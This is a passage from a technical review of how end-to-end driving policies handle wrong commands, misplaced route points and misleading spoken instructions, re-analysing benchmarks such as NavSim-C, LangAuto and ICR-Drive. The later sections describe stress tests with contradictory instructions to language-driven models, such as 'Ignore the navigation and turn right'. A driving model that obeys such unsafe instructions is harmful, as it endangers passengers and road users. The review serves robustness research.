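| Image input | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 7, 4 | 16 | 40–98% |
| Auxiliary task | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 3 | 68–92% |

The segmentation-input agent completed every ordinary trip but drove unsafely on more than half of the wrong commands. The auxiliary-task agent failed up to a third of ordinary trips, depending on the conditions, but drove unsafely on only 3 of 60 wrong commands. Success on ordinary trips did not predict how an agent responded to a wrong command. The contrast is slightly smaller than the ranges suggest because all the wrong-command drives took place in the training town. In training conditions, the auxiliary-task agent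 completed 90% of ordinary trips and the image-input agent completed 82%.

The type of junction mattered about as much as the agent. Over all five agents, 3 of 100 drives were unsafe where there was no right turn, 29 where there was no left turn and 58 where there was no road ahead. Carton and colleagues think the missing right turn was easy because a pavement always runs along the right side of the car and keeps it on course. At junctions without a left turn, the segmentation-input agent turned left anyway on all ten drives. On half of its drives there, LBC drifted slightly to the left and then stopped abruptly in the middle of the junction. Its controller sets the target speed from the spacing of the points along the planned path, so it probably stopped because those points had bunched together.

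A missing road ahead is harder because going straight, which is safe at the other two junction types, leads into a wall. A car that always went straight would drive safely at the 20 junctions with a road ahead and unsafely at the other ten, for 20 unsafe drives out of 60. That is better than LBC or the segmentation-input agent. "Follow lane" was therefore a real test only at the junctions without a road ahead, since the car could go straight at the others. On the 50 drives where the road forced a choice and no turn command came, 22 were unsafe, 18 of them by LBC and the segmentation-input agent.

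The count of unsafe drives also doesn't measure how bad each one was. When LBC was told to go straight where there was no road, it usually drove into whatever was in front of it. MaRLn also kept going straight but rarely collided, because it stopped in the middle of the junction. Each of those stops counts the same as a crash. Carton and colleagues don't report collisions and stops separately, so readers can't re-rank the agents by severity.

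### Testing the explanations

Carton and colleagues were not surprised by the result for LBC. In their view, supervised learning never shows an agent how to deal with errors, because the errors are not in the dataset. This argument from missing pairs is sound but limited, and it fits LBC poorly because LBC's student had a target for every command in every training state. The worst of the five agents had learned by reinforcement, and Carton and colleagues themselves conclude that trial and error alone is not enough. With only one imitation learner in the comparison, the experiment can't show that imitation itself is at fault.

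In their account, the segmentation-input agent learned to begin a turn in the commanded direction and then correct its path using the lane lines of the road it was joining. There are no lines inside the junction, and after an impossible command there is no road to join, so no lines ever appear and the car keeps turning. The camera agents had trained on blurred and rainy images in which lane lines were often invisible, so they may have learned to use the pavement as well.

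This fits the impossible left turn, where all ten drives were unsafe. It fits the six unsafe "follow lane" drives at the same junctions less obviously, since a road with lines lay straight ahead. Under the missing-pairs argument, those six would result from the lack of "follow lane" examples inside junctions. Carton and colleagues suggest a good test of their account, randomly removing parts of the label map during training, but leave it to future work. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that better perception would not be enough, because this agent had flawless labels for everything in view and still turned where there was no road.

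Carton and colleagues' main positive claim is that learning to label the image while learning to drive makes an agent more robust. Their best-controlled comparison is between the image-input agent (16 unsafe drives) and the auxiliary-task agent (3), which had the same learning algorithm, reward and type of image network. However, the auxiliary task was not the only difference between them, because the image-input agent started from layers pretrained on labelling and the auxiliary-task agent started from scratch. The image-input agent was also a worse driver in general, so some of its 16 unsafe drives may have been ordinary bad turns. Driving the same 30 junctions with correct commands would have shown how many, but they report no such drives.

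They also suspect that separating perception from control makes an agent less robust, because MaRLn's image layers stayed frozen while it learned to drive. But MaRLn also differs from the auxiliary-task agent in its learning algorithm, reward and image network size, and any of these could account for the gap between 13 and 3.

Chance could also explain some of these differences. If the 60 drives were independent, 3 unsafe drives would be consistent with a true unsafe rate of roughly 2–14%, 13 with 13–34%, and 16 with 17–39%. So the auxiliary-task agent does look better than the image-input agent, but MaRLn and the image-input agent are indistinguishable. The drives aren't fully independent, since each junction appears twice. The ranges also account only for chance in which junctions were chosen. Carton and colleagues report one trained network per design, and a second one trained from different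 random weights could well behave differently.

The networks tested show that a network can complete every ordinary trip and still drive unsafely when given most wrong commands. A network can also respond well to commands absent from its training. When told to go straight where there was no road ahead, the auxiliary-task agent safely turned left or right in all ten trials. If the training data lacks a pairing of command and situation, the response depends on chance and the network's design, and is sometimes safe.

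### NavSim-C: wrong commands on recorded streets

Carton and colleagues tested small networks in an empty simulated town. In October 2026, Xie and colleagues studied the same question in much larger models, using real camera images. Their benchmark, NavSim-C, has 300 NAVSIM scenes in which they replaced the original command with one for a dangerous left or right turn. In 174 scenes the turn would take the car off the drivable area or into the oncoming lane, and in 126 it would cause a collision with another road user. Because NAVSIM uses the same command for turning left and for changing to the left lane, the benchmark includes only scenes in which both manoeuvres would be unsafe.

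They tested four vision-language-action models. The drivable-area column gives the share of plans that stayed on the road, and progress is the EP subscore, out of 100.

| Model | PDM score, ordinary | PDM score, NavSim-C | Drivable area, ordinary → NavSim-C | Progress, ordinary → NavSim-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 88.2 | 70.7 | 94.9 → 79.0 | 82.4 → 66.6 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.0 | 76.9 | 95.2 → 87.0 | 80.7 → 71.0 |
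| ReCogDrive | 90.5 | 81.7 | 97.7 → 91.3 | 85.8 → 76.7 |
| CuriousVLA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 97.2 → 93.0 | 88.0 → 85.4 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the models follow commands blindly, without reference to the scene. The scores don't support so strong a reading.

AutoVLA's fall of 17.5 points doesn't measure the effect of the wrong commands alone, because the ordinary scores don't come from the same 300 scenes with their original commands. The appendix doesn't give their source, but the scores themselves rule out those 300 scenes. In any one scene, a plan either stays on the drivable area or doesn't, so the average over 300 scenes must be a whole number divided by 300. AutoVLA's ordinary figure of 94.9% is impossible for 300 scenes, because 284 would give 94.7% and 285 would give 95.0%. The ordinary figures for CuriousVLA and DriveVLA-W0 are also impossible, while all four NavSim-C figures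 are possible.

The ordinary scores therefore come from other scenes, most likely NAVSIM's full test set of about 12,000. Xie and colleagues picked the 300 scenes because a kerb or another vehicle was dangerously close, so they are probably harder than average even with the right command. If AutoVLA scored 80 on them with correct commands, the wrong commands would account for only about 9 of the 17.5 points. Running the four models on these scenes again with the original commands would take little work and would show how much of the difference the wrong commands caused.

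The scores also limit how often the models can have obeyed. By design, carrying out the command leads to a collision or off the proper carriageway in all 300 scenes, and most such outcomes score zero. An average of 70.7 allows at most 87 zeros, so AutoVLA, the worst of the four, scored above zero in at least 213 scenes (71%). Some of those plans may still have been unsafe, since the subscore for driving in the oncoming lane doesn't count toward the total, and AutoVLA's fell from 97.6 to 86.0. Other plans may have begun a turn without reaching the kerb or the other car within four seconds. Even so, "blindly" is too strong a word for AutoVLA's behaviour.

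Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because all four planned for the same scenes under the same wrong commands. AutoVLA and CuriousVLA were 2.4 points apart on ordinary scenes and 13.7 points apart on NavSim-C. They probably do respond differently to wrong commands, but part of the larger gap may come from a difference in driving skill that appears only in hard scenes. Gao and colleagues found that, even with correct commands, AutoVLA passed only 13–42% of turns in closed-loop simulators, depending on the simulator, and 67% of straight stretches in one of them.

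The PDM score also penalizes some good responses. Wu and colleagues explain that NAVSIM measures progress along the human driver's path. A car may lose progress because it started the wrong turn or because it braked when the command made no sense. A plan that stopped completely, with no progress and full marks for everything else, would score (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58, even where a careful driver would also stop. The lower progress scores of AutoVLA, DriveVLA-W0 and ReCogDrive could therefore reflect obedience to the command, caution or both.

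All of these results are open-loop. NavSim-C tests whether a wrong command makes a model plan something dangerous from a position that a human driver reached. Such a plan is a useful warning because a real car would begin to carry it out, but it doesn't show that the car would crash. A car on the road replans many times in four seconds, and a model that starts to turn might correct itself once the wall fills the camera image.

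Replanning can also make things worse because errors can compound, and *BLUE* (2026) notes that NAVSIM does not capture this. Gao and colleagues examined a model called garage at junctions in one of their simulators. The point two seconds ahead on its planned path was more than a metre from the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself. A car that has already begun a wrong turn is in an even more unusual position, and NavSim-C contains no examples of this.

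CuriousVLA's progress hardly fell on NavSim-C, so most of its plans probably continued along the original route. It may have scored well because it detected that the commanded turn was unsafe, or because it makes little use of the command, as TransFuser seems to in many NAVSIM scenes. In the second case, it would also miss safe turns. NavSim-C can't separate these explanations because Xie and colleagues gave the model no safe alternative commands on these recordings.

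## Routes given as points or drawn paths

A command such as "turn left" specifies which road to take but not where that road is, so the network has to find the opening and the lane in the camera image. A target point is a position on the planned route, normally in the middle of the lane the car should use. A point 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left therefore shows both that the route bears left and where the lane is. A drawn path, like the coloured line on a phone's navigation screen, adds the shape of the route between the car and that point. If the point or path is wrong, it can lead the car onto the pavement or into the oncoming lane, even when the route planner has chosen the correct road.

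### How a position error moves a target point

The policy needs the point relative to the car, so the navigation software computes

$$p = R(-\psi)\,(g - x)$$

where g is the point's position on the map, x is the car's estimated position, ψ is its estimated heading, and R(−ψ) rotates the result so that "ahead" means ahead of the car. A 3-metre error in x displaces p by 3 metres, whether the point is near or far. An error in ψ displaces distant points more than near ones, and a map error in g displaces only that one point.

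The effect of a displacement on the steering depends on the distance. Suppose the car is in the middle of a straight lane, and an error moves the target point 3 metres sideways into the next lane. If the policy steers straight at the point, its direction is wrong by an angle θ with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{3}{d}$$

where d is the distance to the point along the road. For a point 5 metres ahead, θ is 31 degrees. For one 30 metres ahead, it is 5.7 degrees. A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.7 metres to spare on each side of a 3.2-metre lane, so it crosses the lane marking after about 1.2 metres in the near case and 7 metres in the far one. This ignores the car's turning circle, which would delay the crossing, mostly in the near case. At 30 mph, 7 metres takes about half a second. The distant point causes a gentler error, but if nothing corrects it, the car still ends up 3 metres out.

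A policy that is given a route point also receives the camera image, so it doesn't have to steer straight at the point. How much it relies on each input depends on its design and training.

### The target-point shortcut

The first detailed evidence came from an attempt to explain why some networks drove better than expected. A network trained on fixed recordings tends to drift, because a small steering error takes the car to a position no recorded driver was in, the unfamiliar view causes a larger error, and the errors keep growing. Yet around 2022, the leading networks in CARLA completed most of their routes, which were about 1.5 km long. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) noticed that these networks all took target points as input, and suspected that the points were correcting the drift.

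The study trained one version of TransFuser, the camera-and-lidar network, to take commands and another to take target points spaced about 30 metres apart. A command version also received extra training images from a second camera, shifted sideways by up to 1 metre and rotated by up to 5 degrees. The correct path for these images still ran along the middle of the lane, so the network could learn to steer back. The tests used 16 routes in two towns absent from the training data, and each result is the average of nine runs, three for each of three trained networks.

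| Navigation signal | Shifted training views | Route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 56% | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 84% | 0.00 |

A route deviation means the car got more than 30 metres from its route, by drifting or taking a wrong turn. Target points eliminated these deviations. The shifted views, a standard remedy for drift, did not help the command version stay on its route.

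Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lanes to find out how the target points helped. In the training recordings, the driver's path always runs through these points. While the car is in its lane, the network can also follow the road it sees, but once the car is somewhere unfamiliar, the network extends its planned path towards the nearest point. That point is in the middle of the lane, so the car returns to a position like those in the training data and its accumulated steering error disappears. This can happen again at the next point. When the team steered cars onto the pavement in one test, two networks with target points drove back to the road, while TransFuser with commands got stuck.

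This habit is called the target-point shortcut, and it fails when the point is far away around a corner. Suppose the route runs 10 metres ahead to a junction and then 20 metres along the street to the right. A straight line to the end of the route heads 63 degrees to the right, across the corner. At night in an unfamiliar town, TransFuser and another network, TCP, were given correct target points of this kind, but they planned paths that bent towards the points instead of following the street, and drove into the opposing lane.

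The team repeated the comparison with AIM, a simpler network without lidar. Target points raised its route completion from 50% to 86% and cut its route deviations from 0.96 per km to zero. Its Driving Score still went from 27 to 26, because penalties for infractions offset the gain in route completion. Target points therefore helped AIM stay on the route, but there was no sign that they made its driving safer.

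The team also found that their final network steered towards the same side as the target point 92% of the time. This is not strong evidence of a shortcut. The expert driver did so 93% of the time, because a road usually bends towards the next point on the route.

### Giving the network another way to find the lane

Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to how TransFuser summarised the scene. The network builds an 8-by-8 grid of features of the surroundings, seen from above, and then averages all 64 cells into a single list of numbers. The average can show that there is a kerb but not where it is, whereas the target point arrives as exact coordinates. In one of the failed turns, the network's map of the road was fairly accurate but its planned path left the road, so the necessary information was lost somewhere between the map and the path.

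Replacing the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can draw on each cell separately and keeps track of its position, cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per km. In CARLA, objects such as poles stand outside the lanes, so these collisions are a fair measure of how often the car leaves the road. Adding the shifted camera views reduced the figure further, to 0.10. The likely reason is that the network could now find the middle of the lane from the scene and had less need to steer toward the point.

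The shortcut persisted after this fix. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) started from a later TransFuser that already had the new decoder, and reports that this model failed in two ways. When the target point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke into disconnected pieces. When the point was in the next lane or inside a static obstacle, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the hazards around it. Both failures happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility did not cause them.

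A point inside an obstacle resembles an impossible command, and a point in an occupied lane resembles an unsafe one. Both can occur when navigation is working correctly, because a route can run through a lane closed by road works and often includes a lane change before there is a gap in the traffic. The network headed for such points immediately, whereas a careful driver treats them as a direction to head in eventually.

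Nguyen and colleagues blamed the way the target point entered the network. The network received the point in a small recurrent layer (a GRU) that adjusted the path after the scene had been processed, so it had little chance to combine the point with information about walls and other cars. The network also chose its speed without using the point, so when the car was off the route, it could steer sharply towards the point at a speed that did not suit the turn.

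They removed the recurrent layer and fed the point in alongside the scene features. The Driving Score rose from 84.94 to 87.26 on Bench2Drive and from 34.05 to 40.70 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each. The broken paths became much rarer. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had also found in *PlanT 2.0* that a plain linear output layer generally did better than a GRU.

Next, they gave the network three points (the previous one, the current one and the next) and switched to each new point earlier. A single point in the next lane doesn't show whether the car should change lanes now or 20 metres later, and the extra points help settle this. The score on Longest6 v2 rose from 40.70 to 42.13, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. The rise on Bench2Drive, from 87.26 to 89.29, is more convincing. Because they made both changes together, the results don't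 show how much the extra points contributed.

Extra points would not expose every error. If one point is wrong on the map, the other two may not fit with it. But if the car's position estimate is wrong, all three points move by the same amount and still form a plausible route, so the network can detect the error only by comparing the route with the road in the camera image.

The improved network also left its route more often. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker shortcut, since the car no longer steers sharply back towards the target point after drifting. Steering strongly towards target points helps a policy recover from its own mistakes, but also makes it copy any error in the points. Relying on them less protects the policy better against bad points, but it then needs another way to correct its drift.

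A bad target point could also do harm after the car starts to turn towards it. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed a car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic in the other lane, and rotated the car by hand. At about 10–15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic. The expert driver in the training data only pulled out when the road was clear, so the network had learned that a car at an angle is free to go. The planner receives the exact positions of other vehicles, so the error was not a failure to detect them. In the worked example, the nearby displaced point required a turn of 31 degrees, well past this threshold. However, nobody moved a target point in this experiment, so we can only guess whether the two errors would combine in this way.

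### When the test software does the steering

A target point can affect the car even if the network never receives it. UniAD and VAD take commands, but in Bench2Drive they pass their planned paths to a default controller, which also has the route's target point. The controller computes one steering angle towards a spot about 4 metres ahead on the model's path, and another towards the target point. It uses the target-point angle when that angle is smaller or when the tracking error is large. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call this steering overruling. The rule was meant to smooth the steering on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands. In some scenarios, it replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames.

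If a model plans a sharp swerve around an obstacle and the target point is straight ahead, the controller picks the shallower of the two angles and steers the car towards the obstacle.

As the opening section described, UniAD's Driving Score fell sharply without the override, while VAD's barely changed. On the same ten routes, UniAD went from three successes to none, while VAD still had three. The dummy driver, which had no sensors and drove at 5 metres per second, succeeded on two. Ten routes are too few to rank models closely, but UniAD's drop is too large to dismiss. Its ordinary score came largely from the controller following accurate target points.

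The override would also distort an experiment with wrong commands. Suppose a researcher changes the command to "turn left" beside a wall but leaves the target point on the true route, straight ahead. If the network follows the command and plans a sharp left turn, the controller may instead use the smaller angle toward the target point and drive straight on. The network would then appear to have ignored a command it had followed. If the target point is wrong and the network correctly plans to go straight, the network's angle is the smaller one, so the controller keeps it unless the tracking error is large. Anyone who runs such a test on Bench2Drive should switch the override off.

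Only two of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues evaluated use this controller, so it doesn't cast doubt on the other six scores.

### Points at the wrong distance

Bench2Drive's timing fault, which mistimes commands even when the route is correct, comes from how the test software picks points along the route. CARLA stores a route as a few widely spaced points. The software adds points between them, about one per metre, and attaches a command to every point. At any moment, it sends the position and command of one of these points.

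In the training data for UniAD and VAD, the chosen point was between 4.06 and 6.60 metres away in 90% of frames. In the test, the software thinned the route out again before choosing a point. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the point was then typically 64.6 metres ahead for UniAD and 16.6 metres ahead for VAD, and that UniAD's was behind the car in 13.7% of frames. At 30 mph, a car takes about 4.5 seconds to cover UniAD's extra 60 metres, so a command can change several seconds earlier than it did in training.

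Their right-turn example, mentioned in the opening section, shows the danger. When the command changes from "turn right" to "straight" mid-turn, the car's heading and the road layout both still point to completing the turn, but the command is now to go straight across. This combination never occurred in training, and a network that blends the two responses could steer between the roads. The example is a diagram, not a recorded crash, and they don't report how often this happens.

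The repaired route planner keeps the dense route and picks the next point at least 4.06 metres ahead. This reduced the typical distance to the point to about 6 metres for both models and raised both scores, but it did not fully fix VAD's input. The share of frames with the point behind the car rose from 0.6% to 12.7%, because VAD had left its path and the route ran back behind it. A driving mistake can therefore produce an unusual target point even if the navigation software works perfectly.

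With both repairs, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD scored 46.18 across all 220 routes. The team did not check whether the other six models had been trained with differently spaced points.

### Tests with shifted routes

Most experiments with target points assume that the car knows its position very accurately. In the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, the simulated satellite receiver was off by about 0.7 metres on average, and a filter that combined its readings with a model of the car's motion reduced the error to less than 0.1 metres. Such a filter averages out random noise, but it removes much less of the error caused by signals reflected from tall buildings, which can push the estimate in the same direction for several seconds. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that target points may be less accurate on real roads.

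*Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) works with much larger errors. Its method is meant to correct the route itself by placing a path from the public map OpenStreetMap accurately in the car's view. The simulated satellite positions are off by up to 10 metres east–west and up to 10 metres north–south, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. If all offsets in that range are equally likely, the average error is about 7.7 metres, or more than two lanes. Even a policy that relies only lightly on the route would probably need a correction like this before it could use the route.

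*DeepGoal* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how a network responds to random shifts in the drawn route. The network received the camera image and a small map showing the planned route, and marked the part of the image where the car should drive. A separate module combined this with laser measurements of obstacles to choose the steering. The team trained the network on 21 drives around a university campus before shifting the routes.

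| Shift of the drawn route | Overlap with the human driver's path | Difference in direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 9.1° |
| Up to 1 m | 76.5% | 9.9° |
| 1–2.5 m | 76.1% | 10.3° |
| 2.5–5 m | 75.9% | 10.5° |

Even the largest shifts barely changed the output. Ma and colleagues explain that the drawing still showed the general direction, and the network could find the road in the image. This is plausible, but the test was easy. The campus route was mostly straight, so a network that ignored the drawing would also do well. The test was also open-loop, and Ma and colleagues report no scores for their network without a drawn route.

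They also tried three false routes (straight on, left and right) on three kinds of road. At a crossroads, the marked area followed whichever route they drew. On a straight road and at a T-junction, where some of the routes were impossible, the network still marked a sensible area along the road. A good policy needs to do both, but the evidence is a few example images.

In newer closed-loop tests, Gao and colleagues ran the model garage in photorealistic simulators. The model takes three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres along the route, and no command. When it was trained without target points, its pass rate on turns was 7, 19 and 29 percentage points lower in the three simulators, largely because it went straight on or turned the wrong way. Small errors in the points seemed to matter less. Moving the points exactly onto the human driver's path fixed 6 of 12 failed turns, but a control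 change that only delivered them 0.2 seconds late fixed 4 of the 12. A small effect is plausible, since moving a point 3 metres sideways at a distance of 40 metres changes its direction by only about 4 degrees.

Gao and colleagues also measured how far a shifted route pulls a plan. They tested their own policy, which they built from an open-source lane-keeping model to take both a route and a command. In a version that had only continued its ordinary training, shifting the route by 1.75 metres moved the planned path by 0.3 metres (17% of the shift), which a car in a typical city lane has room for.

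They then trained the policy to recover from mistakes by pushing the car off its line at junctions and teaching it to return, with an accurate route as input. After a push, the trained policy drove 23 of 27 turns without incident, compared with 14 for the version without this training. But the same 1.75-metre shift in the route now moved the car's path by 0.67 metres, or 38% of the shift, which uses up nearly all the spare room in the lane. The policy had apparently learned to recover by following the route. The CARLA networks had learned much the same shortcut, in a different simulator and with a different kind of network.

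Recovery training had a drawback in Odyssey, a simulator whose routes lie metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 turns that the original policy drove cleanly, the retrained policy managed only 2 with Odyssey's own route, but 11 with a route that followed the lane. The network and the turns were the same in both runs, and every route led down the correct road, so the difference came from how accurately the route was drawn. The effect is large, though the sample is small.

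An obvious remedy is to make the route unreliable during training. The researchers shifted the route by up to 3 metres in two out of three training drives, while still teaching the policy to return to the true lane. The retrained policy's reliance on the route fell back to 0.18 of the shift, and it still handled 21 of 27 pushes. With Odyssey's own route, it drove 6 of the 12 turns cleanly, which is better than 2. The original policy had driven all 12 by definition, so a retrained version could not do better.

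Over the full set of Odyssey turns, policies trained with shifted routes passed 8–9 percentage points more turns than the policies they started from. But one of those original policies also improved when the team continued training it for just as long without new data, and compared with that policy, the team could not detect an advantage from the shifted routes. The training reduced the policy's dependence on an accurate route, but it has not yet been shown to make the car better at turning.

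## Instructions in ordinary language

A route planner can output the wrong command or misplace a target point, but its signal always has the same form, while the wording of language instructions varies. The policy should steer the same way for "turn left", "take the next left" and "left here, please". An instruction can also be incomplete, such as "turn up ahead", which omits the direction. And a passenger can ask for things that no route planner would output, such as speeding up while somebody is crossing the road.

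One sentence can combine a good request with a bad one. For example, "Turn left without stopping" gives both a direction and a way of driving. If a pedestrian is on the crossing, a careful driver still turns left but waits first. This conflict doesn't arise for a policy that takes commands, because a command gives only the direction.

Most policies that take sentences split them into tokens (words or parts of words), which a language model processes together with features from the camera images. Further layers turn the result into a planned path. This is a joined input, like the one Codevilla and colleagues used for commands, so the design doesn't force the path to depend on the sentence. The training data also has much larger gaps than it does for commands. A researcher can try all six of CARLA's commands at every junction in a town, but can only sample the sentences a passenger might say.

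### Early tests with impossible instructions

People giving directions often ask for things a driving policy was not trained to do. For *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions*, Roh, Paxton and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing a driving game. One drove without knowing the map, and the other read the map and gave spoken directions. The team counted 4,889 expressions. In 913 of them, the speaker asked for something outside the manoeuvres the team planned to train, and another 379 contained no meaningful instruction. Speakers also repeated themselves and cancelled earlier directions. The team removed both groups of unusable expressions, about a quarter of the total, and built its training sentences from templates, so the policy learned from much tidier language than the players had used.

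The policy has two levels. An upper network turns the sentence into a series of sub-tasks (left, right, straight, follow lane), and a lower network drives from the image until it detects that the current sub-task is complete. Roh and colleagues chose how the car should respond to impossible instructions, training it to go straight on if it could not make the turn and to stop if there was no road ahead.

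They then tested three versions on impossible instructions in a town absent from the training data. The version whose upper network received only the sentence responded correctly 74% of the time, compared with 97% and 95% for the two versions whose upper network also received the image. All three were always correct on single instructions, so the difference came entirely from two-step instructions such as "left, then right". The sentence-only upper network could not detect that a turn was impossible, so the lower network, which received the image, must have rejected it.

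These are good results for an easy version of the problem. The image was an error-free map of which pixels were road. It showed no pedestrians or other cars, so the test could only cover instructions that the road layout made impossible. The team evaluated this version of the training only on impossible instructions, so a network that had become too ready to go straight on would also have scored well.

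In a separate demonstration, a user interrupted the car with new instructions at random moments. The car finished its current manoeuvre before starting the next one. This makes sense when "turn right" arrives halfway through a left turn, but the same rule would delay an urgent "stop".

Four years later, *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) made bad instructions part of a closed-loop benchmark, LangAuto. The LMDrive policy combines camera and lidar data with a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict the car's next few positions and whether the current instruction is complete. LangAuto covers eight CARLA towns, and the policy's only navigation signal is the instruction, given as a sentence.

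LangAuto gives misleading instructions at random about 5% of the time, for one or two seconds each. The car should reject them and drive safely until the next correct instruction arrives. The type of road determines which misleading instruction LangAuto gives. The car may receive an instruction to change lanes on a single-lane road, to turn where there is no junction, or to take a roundabout exit on an ordinary street. These instructions all conflict with the road layout or its rules, regardless of what other road users are doing.

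The misleading instructions are few and brief. If 5% means one instruction in twenty, a full route of about 20 instructions contains one misleading instruction on average, and only about one in four of the shortest routes contains any. At 30 mph, a car travels 13–27 metres in one or two seconds, so a car that starts to obey may not get far before the correct instruction returns. A policy that responds slowly to every new instruction would also pass, even if it couldn't recognise the misleading ones.

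If a car follows a misleading instruction far enough to leave its route, LangAuto ends the run as a failure, and the car earns no points for the rest of the route. Shao and colleagues report no scores for the same routes without misleading instructions, so their results can't show how much these instructions lower the score. They illustrate one success, in which LMDrive was told to turn right from a left-only lane and planned a slower, safe path.

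They also tested helpful sentences. When a passenger warned of a hazard ("watch for walkers up front"), one version of LMDrive hit 0.17 vehicles per kilometre instead of 0.33 and ran 0.50 red lights per kilometre instead of 0.92. Language can make a policy safer as well as less safe. But LMDrive was a weak driver even with ordinary instructions and no warnings, running almost one red light per kilometre, so an infraction that follows a bad instruction may not have been caused by that instruction.

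### The same route in different words

To isolate the effect of wording, *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) replayed LangAuto routes with the same weather, traffic density and random seed, and changed only the instructions. It tested LMDrive and *BEVDriver* (Winter, Azer and Flohr, 2025), a similar system that gives its language model a view of the surroundings from above. Neither system received extra training.

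The instruction "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" shows the four kinds of rewording:

- A paraphrase keeps the meaning: "Just up ahead, take a left."
- An ambiguous version drops a qualifier: "Make a turn up ahead."
- A noisy version contains typing errors, odd punctuation or capitals.
- A misleading version contradicts the original: "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

Each route had eight variants of each kind, all from fixed templates. Hamid and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rewordings by the language model GPT-4o. In the table, each pair of Driving Scores lists the template result first and the GPT-4o result second. The shortest routes are under 150 metres long, and the full routes are over 500 metres.

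| Wording | LMDrive, shortest | BEVDriver, shortest | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 70.20 | 35.63 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase | 55.46, 53.04 | 61.22, 61.31 | 40.75, 43.61 | 43.31, 41.25 |
| Ambiguous | 55.22, 36.63 | 60.44, 60.58 | 28.54, 29.51 | 31.25, 34.33 |
| Noisy | 56.03, 55.21 | 69.67, 68.24 | 45.07, 30.59 | 42.78, 46.18 |
| Misleading | 36.76, 42.99 | 37.70, 57.42 | 31.24, 27.76 | 34.65, 28.85 |

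On the shortest routes, the contradictory templates roughly halved LMDrive's score, from 70.40 to 36.76, and BEVDriver's, from 70.20 to 37.70. Paraphrases and typing errors also lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points on these routes, although they didn't change the meaning.

The full routes are harder to interpret. Typing errors from the templates raised LMDrive's score by 9.44 points, while those from GPT-4o lowered it by 5.04. There is no good reason for misspelt directions to help a car, so chance probably explains some of this. Even with a fixed seed, two drives can diverge because a slightly different steering angle at the start can change which car brakes at the next junction.

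Hamid and colleagues report no repeated runs, but Shao and colleagues ran their models three times. They tested LMDrive with five pretrained language models, and its score on the full routes varied between runs by ±1.5 to ±3.8 points, depending on the language model. If these are standard deviations, two single runs would typically differ by about 2 to 5 points. The gain of 9.44 points is larger than that, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. LMDrive may have a real but unpredictable reaction to spelling, so the result doesn't show that typing errors help.

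The losses on the shortest routes are more convincing because paraphrases and typing errors, whether from templates or GPT-4o, all lowered LMDrive's score by 14 to 17 points. However, all four losses are measured from the same original score of 70.40, while the best version of LMDrive averaged 66.5 in the tests by Shao and colleagues. If luck raised the original score by about 4 points, each loss is about 4 points too large.

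Hamid and colleagues probably reused published scores for BEVDriver with the original wording. Its Driving Scores of 70.2 and 48.9 and route completion figures of 81.3% and 59.7% are the same as those Winter and colleagues had published, and new runs would hardly ever reproduce all four so exactly. If so, BEVDriver's losses also include the effect of any difference between the two teams' set-ups, and its comparison with the original wording isn't matched as the experiment intended.

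Comparing the reworded runs with each other avoids this problem. On the shortest routes, BEVDriver scored 23.5 points lower with contradictory templates than with paraphrased ones. With GPT-4o's sentences, the gap was 3.9 points. The effect of a contradictory instruction therefore depends heavily on its phrasing, and a test with one set of phrases is a poor guide to results with another.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on phrasing. Each system received 128 driving requests in three equivalent wordings. SimLingo, a VLA that drives from camera images, succeeded with at least one wording on 15 requests but with all three on only 6. For NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, the figures were 16 and 4. LMDrive was more consistent, with 17 and 14. In one case, SimLingo turned left for all three versions of "turn left at this intersection" but failed the safety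 check on two of them. Each system drove each wording only once, so ordinary variation between drives could explain some of these changes too.

### When a lower score reflects obedience

ICR-Drive replaces the original instruction with the contradictory one, so the network never receives the navigation signal mentioned in "Ignore the navigation and turn right." If the road to the right is open, the instruction is an off-route command and the policy should obey it.

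LangAuto would still penalise a car for safely obeying the contradictory instruction. A car that obeys at a junction halfway along its route scores about 50, while one that ignores the instruction and happens to make the original turn can score 100. Some of the fall from 70.40 to 36.76 would therefore occur even with an ideal driver. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that this result measures how easily a contradictory instruction overrides the goal, and they keep it separate from the other three kinds of rewording.

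Ambiguous instructions need the same caution, although Hamid and colleagues count them as preserving the goal. At a crossroads, "make a turn up ahead" could mean left or right. A policy that can't ask which one the passenger meant has to guess, and even a perfect driver would guess wrong about half the time.

The way the runs ended supports this reading. With ambiguous and contradictory instructions, failed runs mostly ended because the car had left its route. With typing errors, the car more often got stuck or ran out of time. But a car can leave its route without obeying the instruction. *Cartender* (2026) gave models two different requests in the same scene and checked whether the predicted path matched each one. SimLingo fulfilled both requests in 50% of pairs and LMDrive in only 3.2%. A new sentence can evidently change LMDrive's path without producing the requested manoeuvre. ICR-Drive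 reports only totals for whole routes, but separating obedience from confusion would require recording which road the car took at each junction and whether that road was safe to take.

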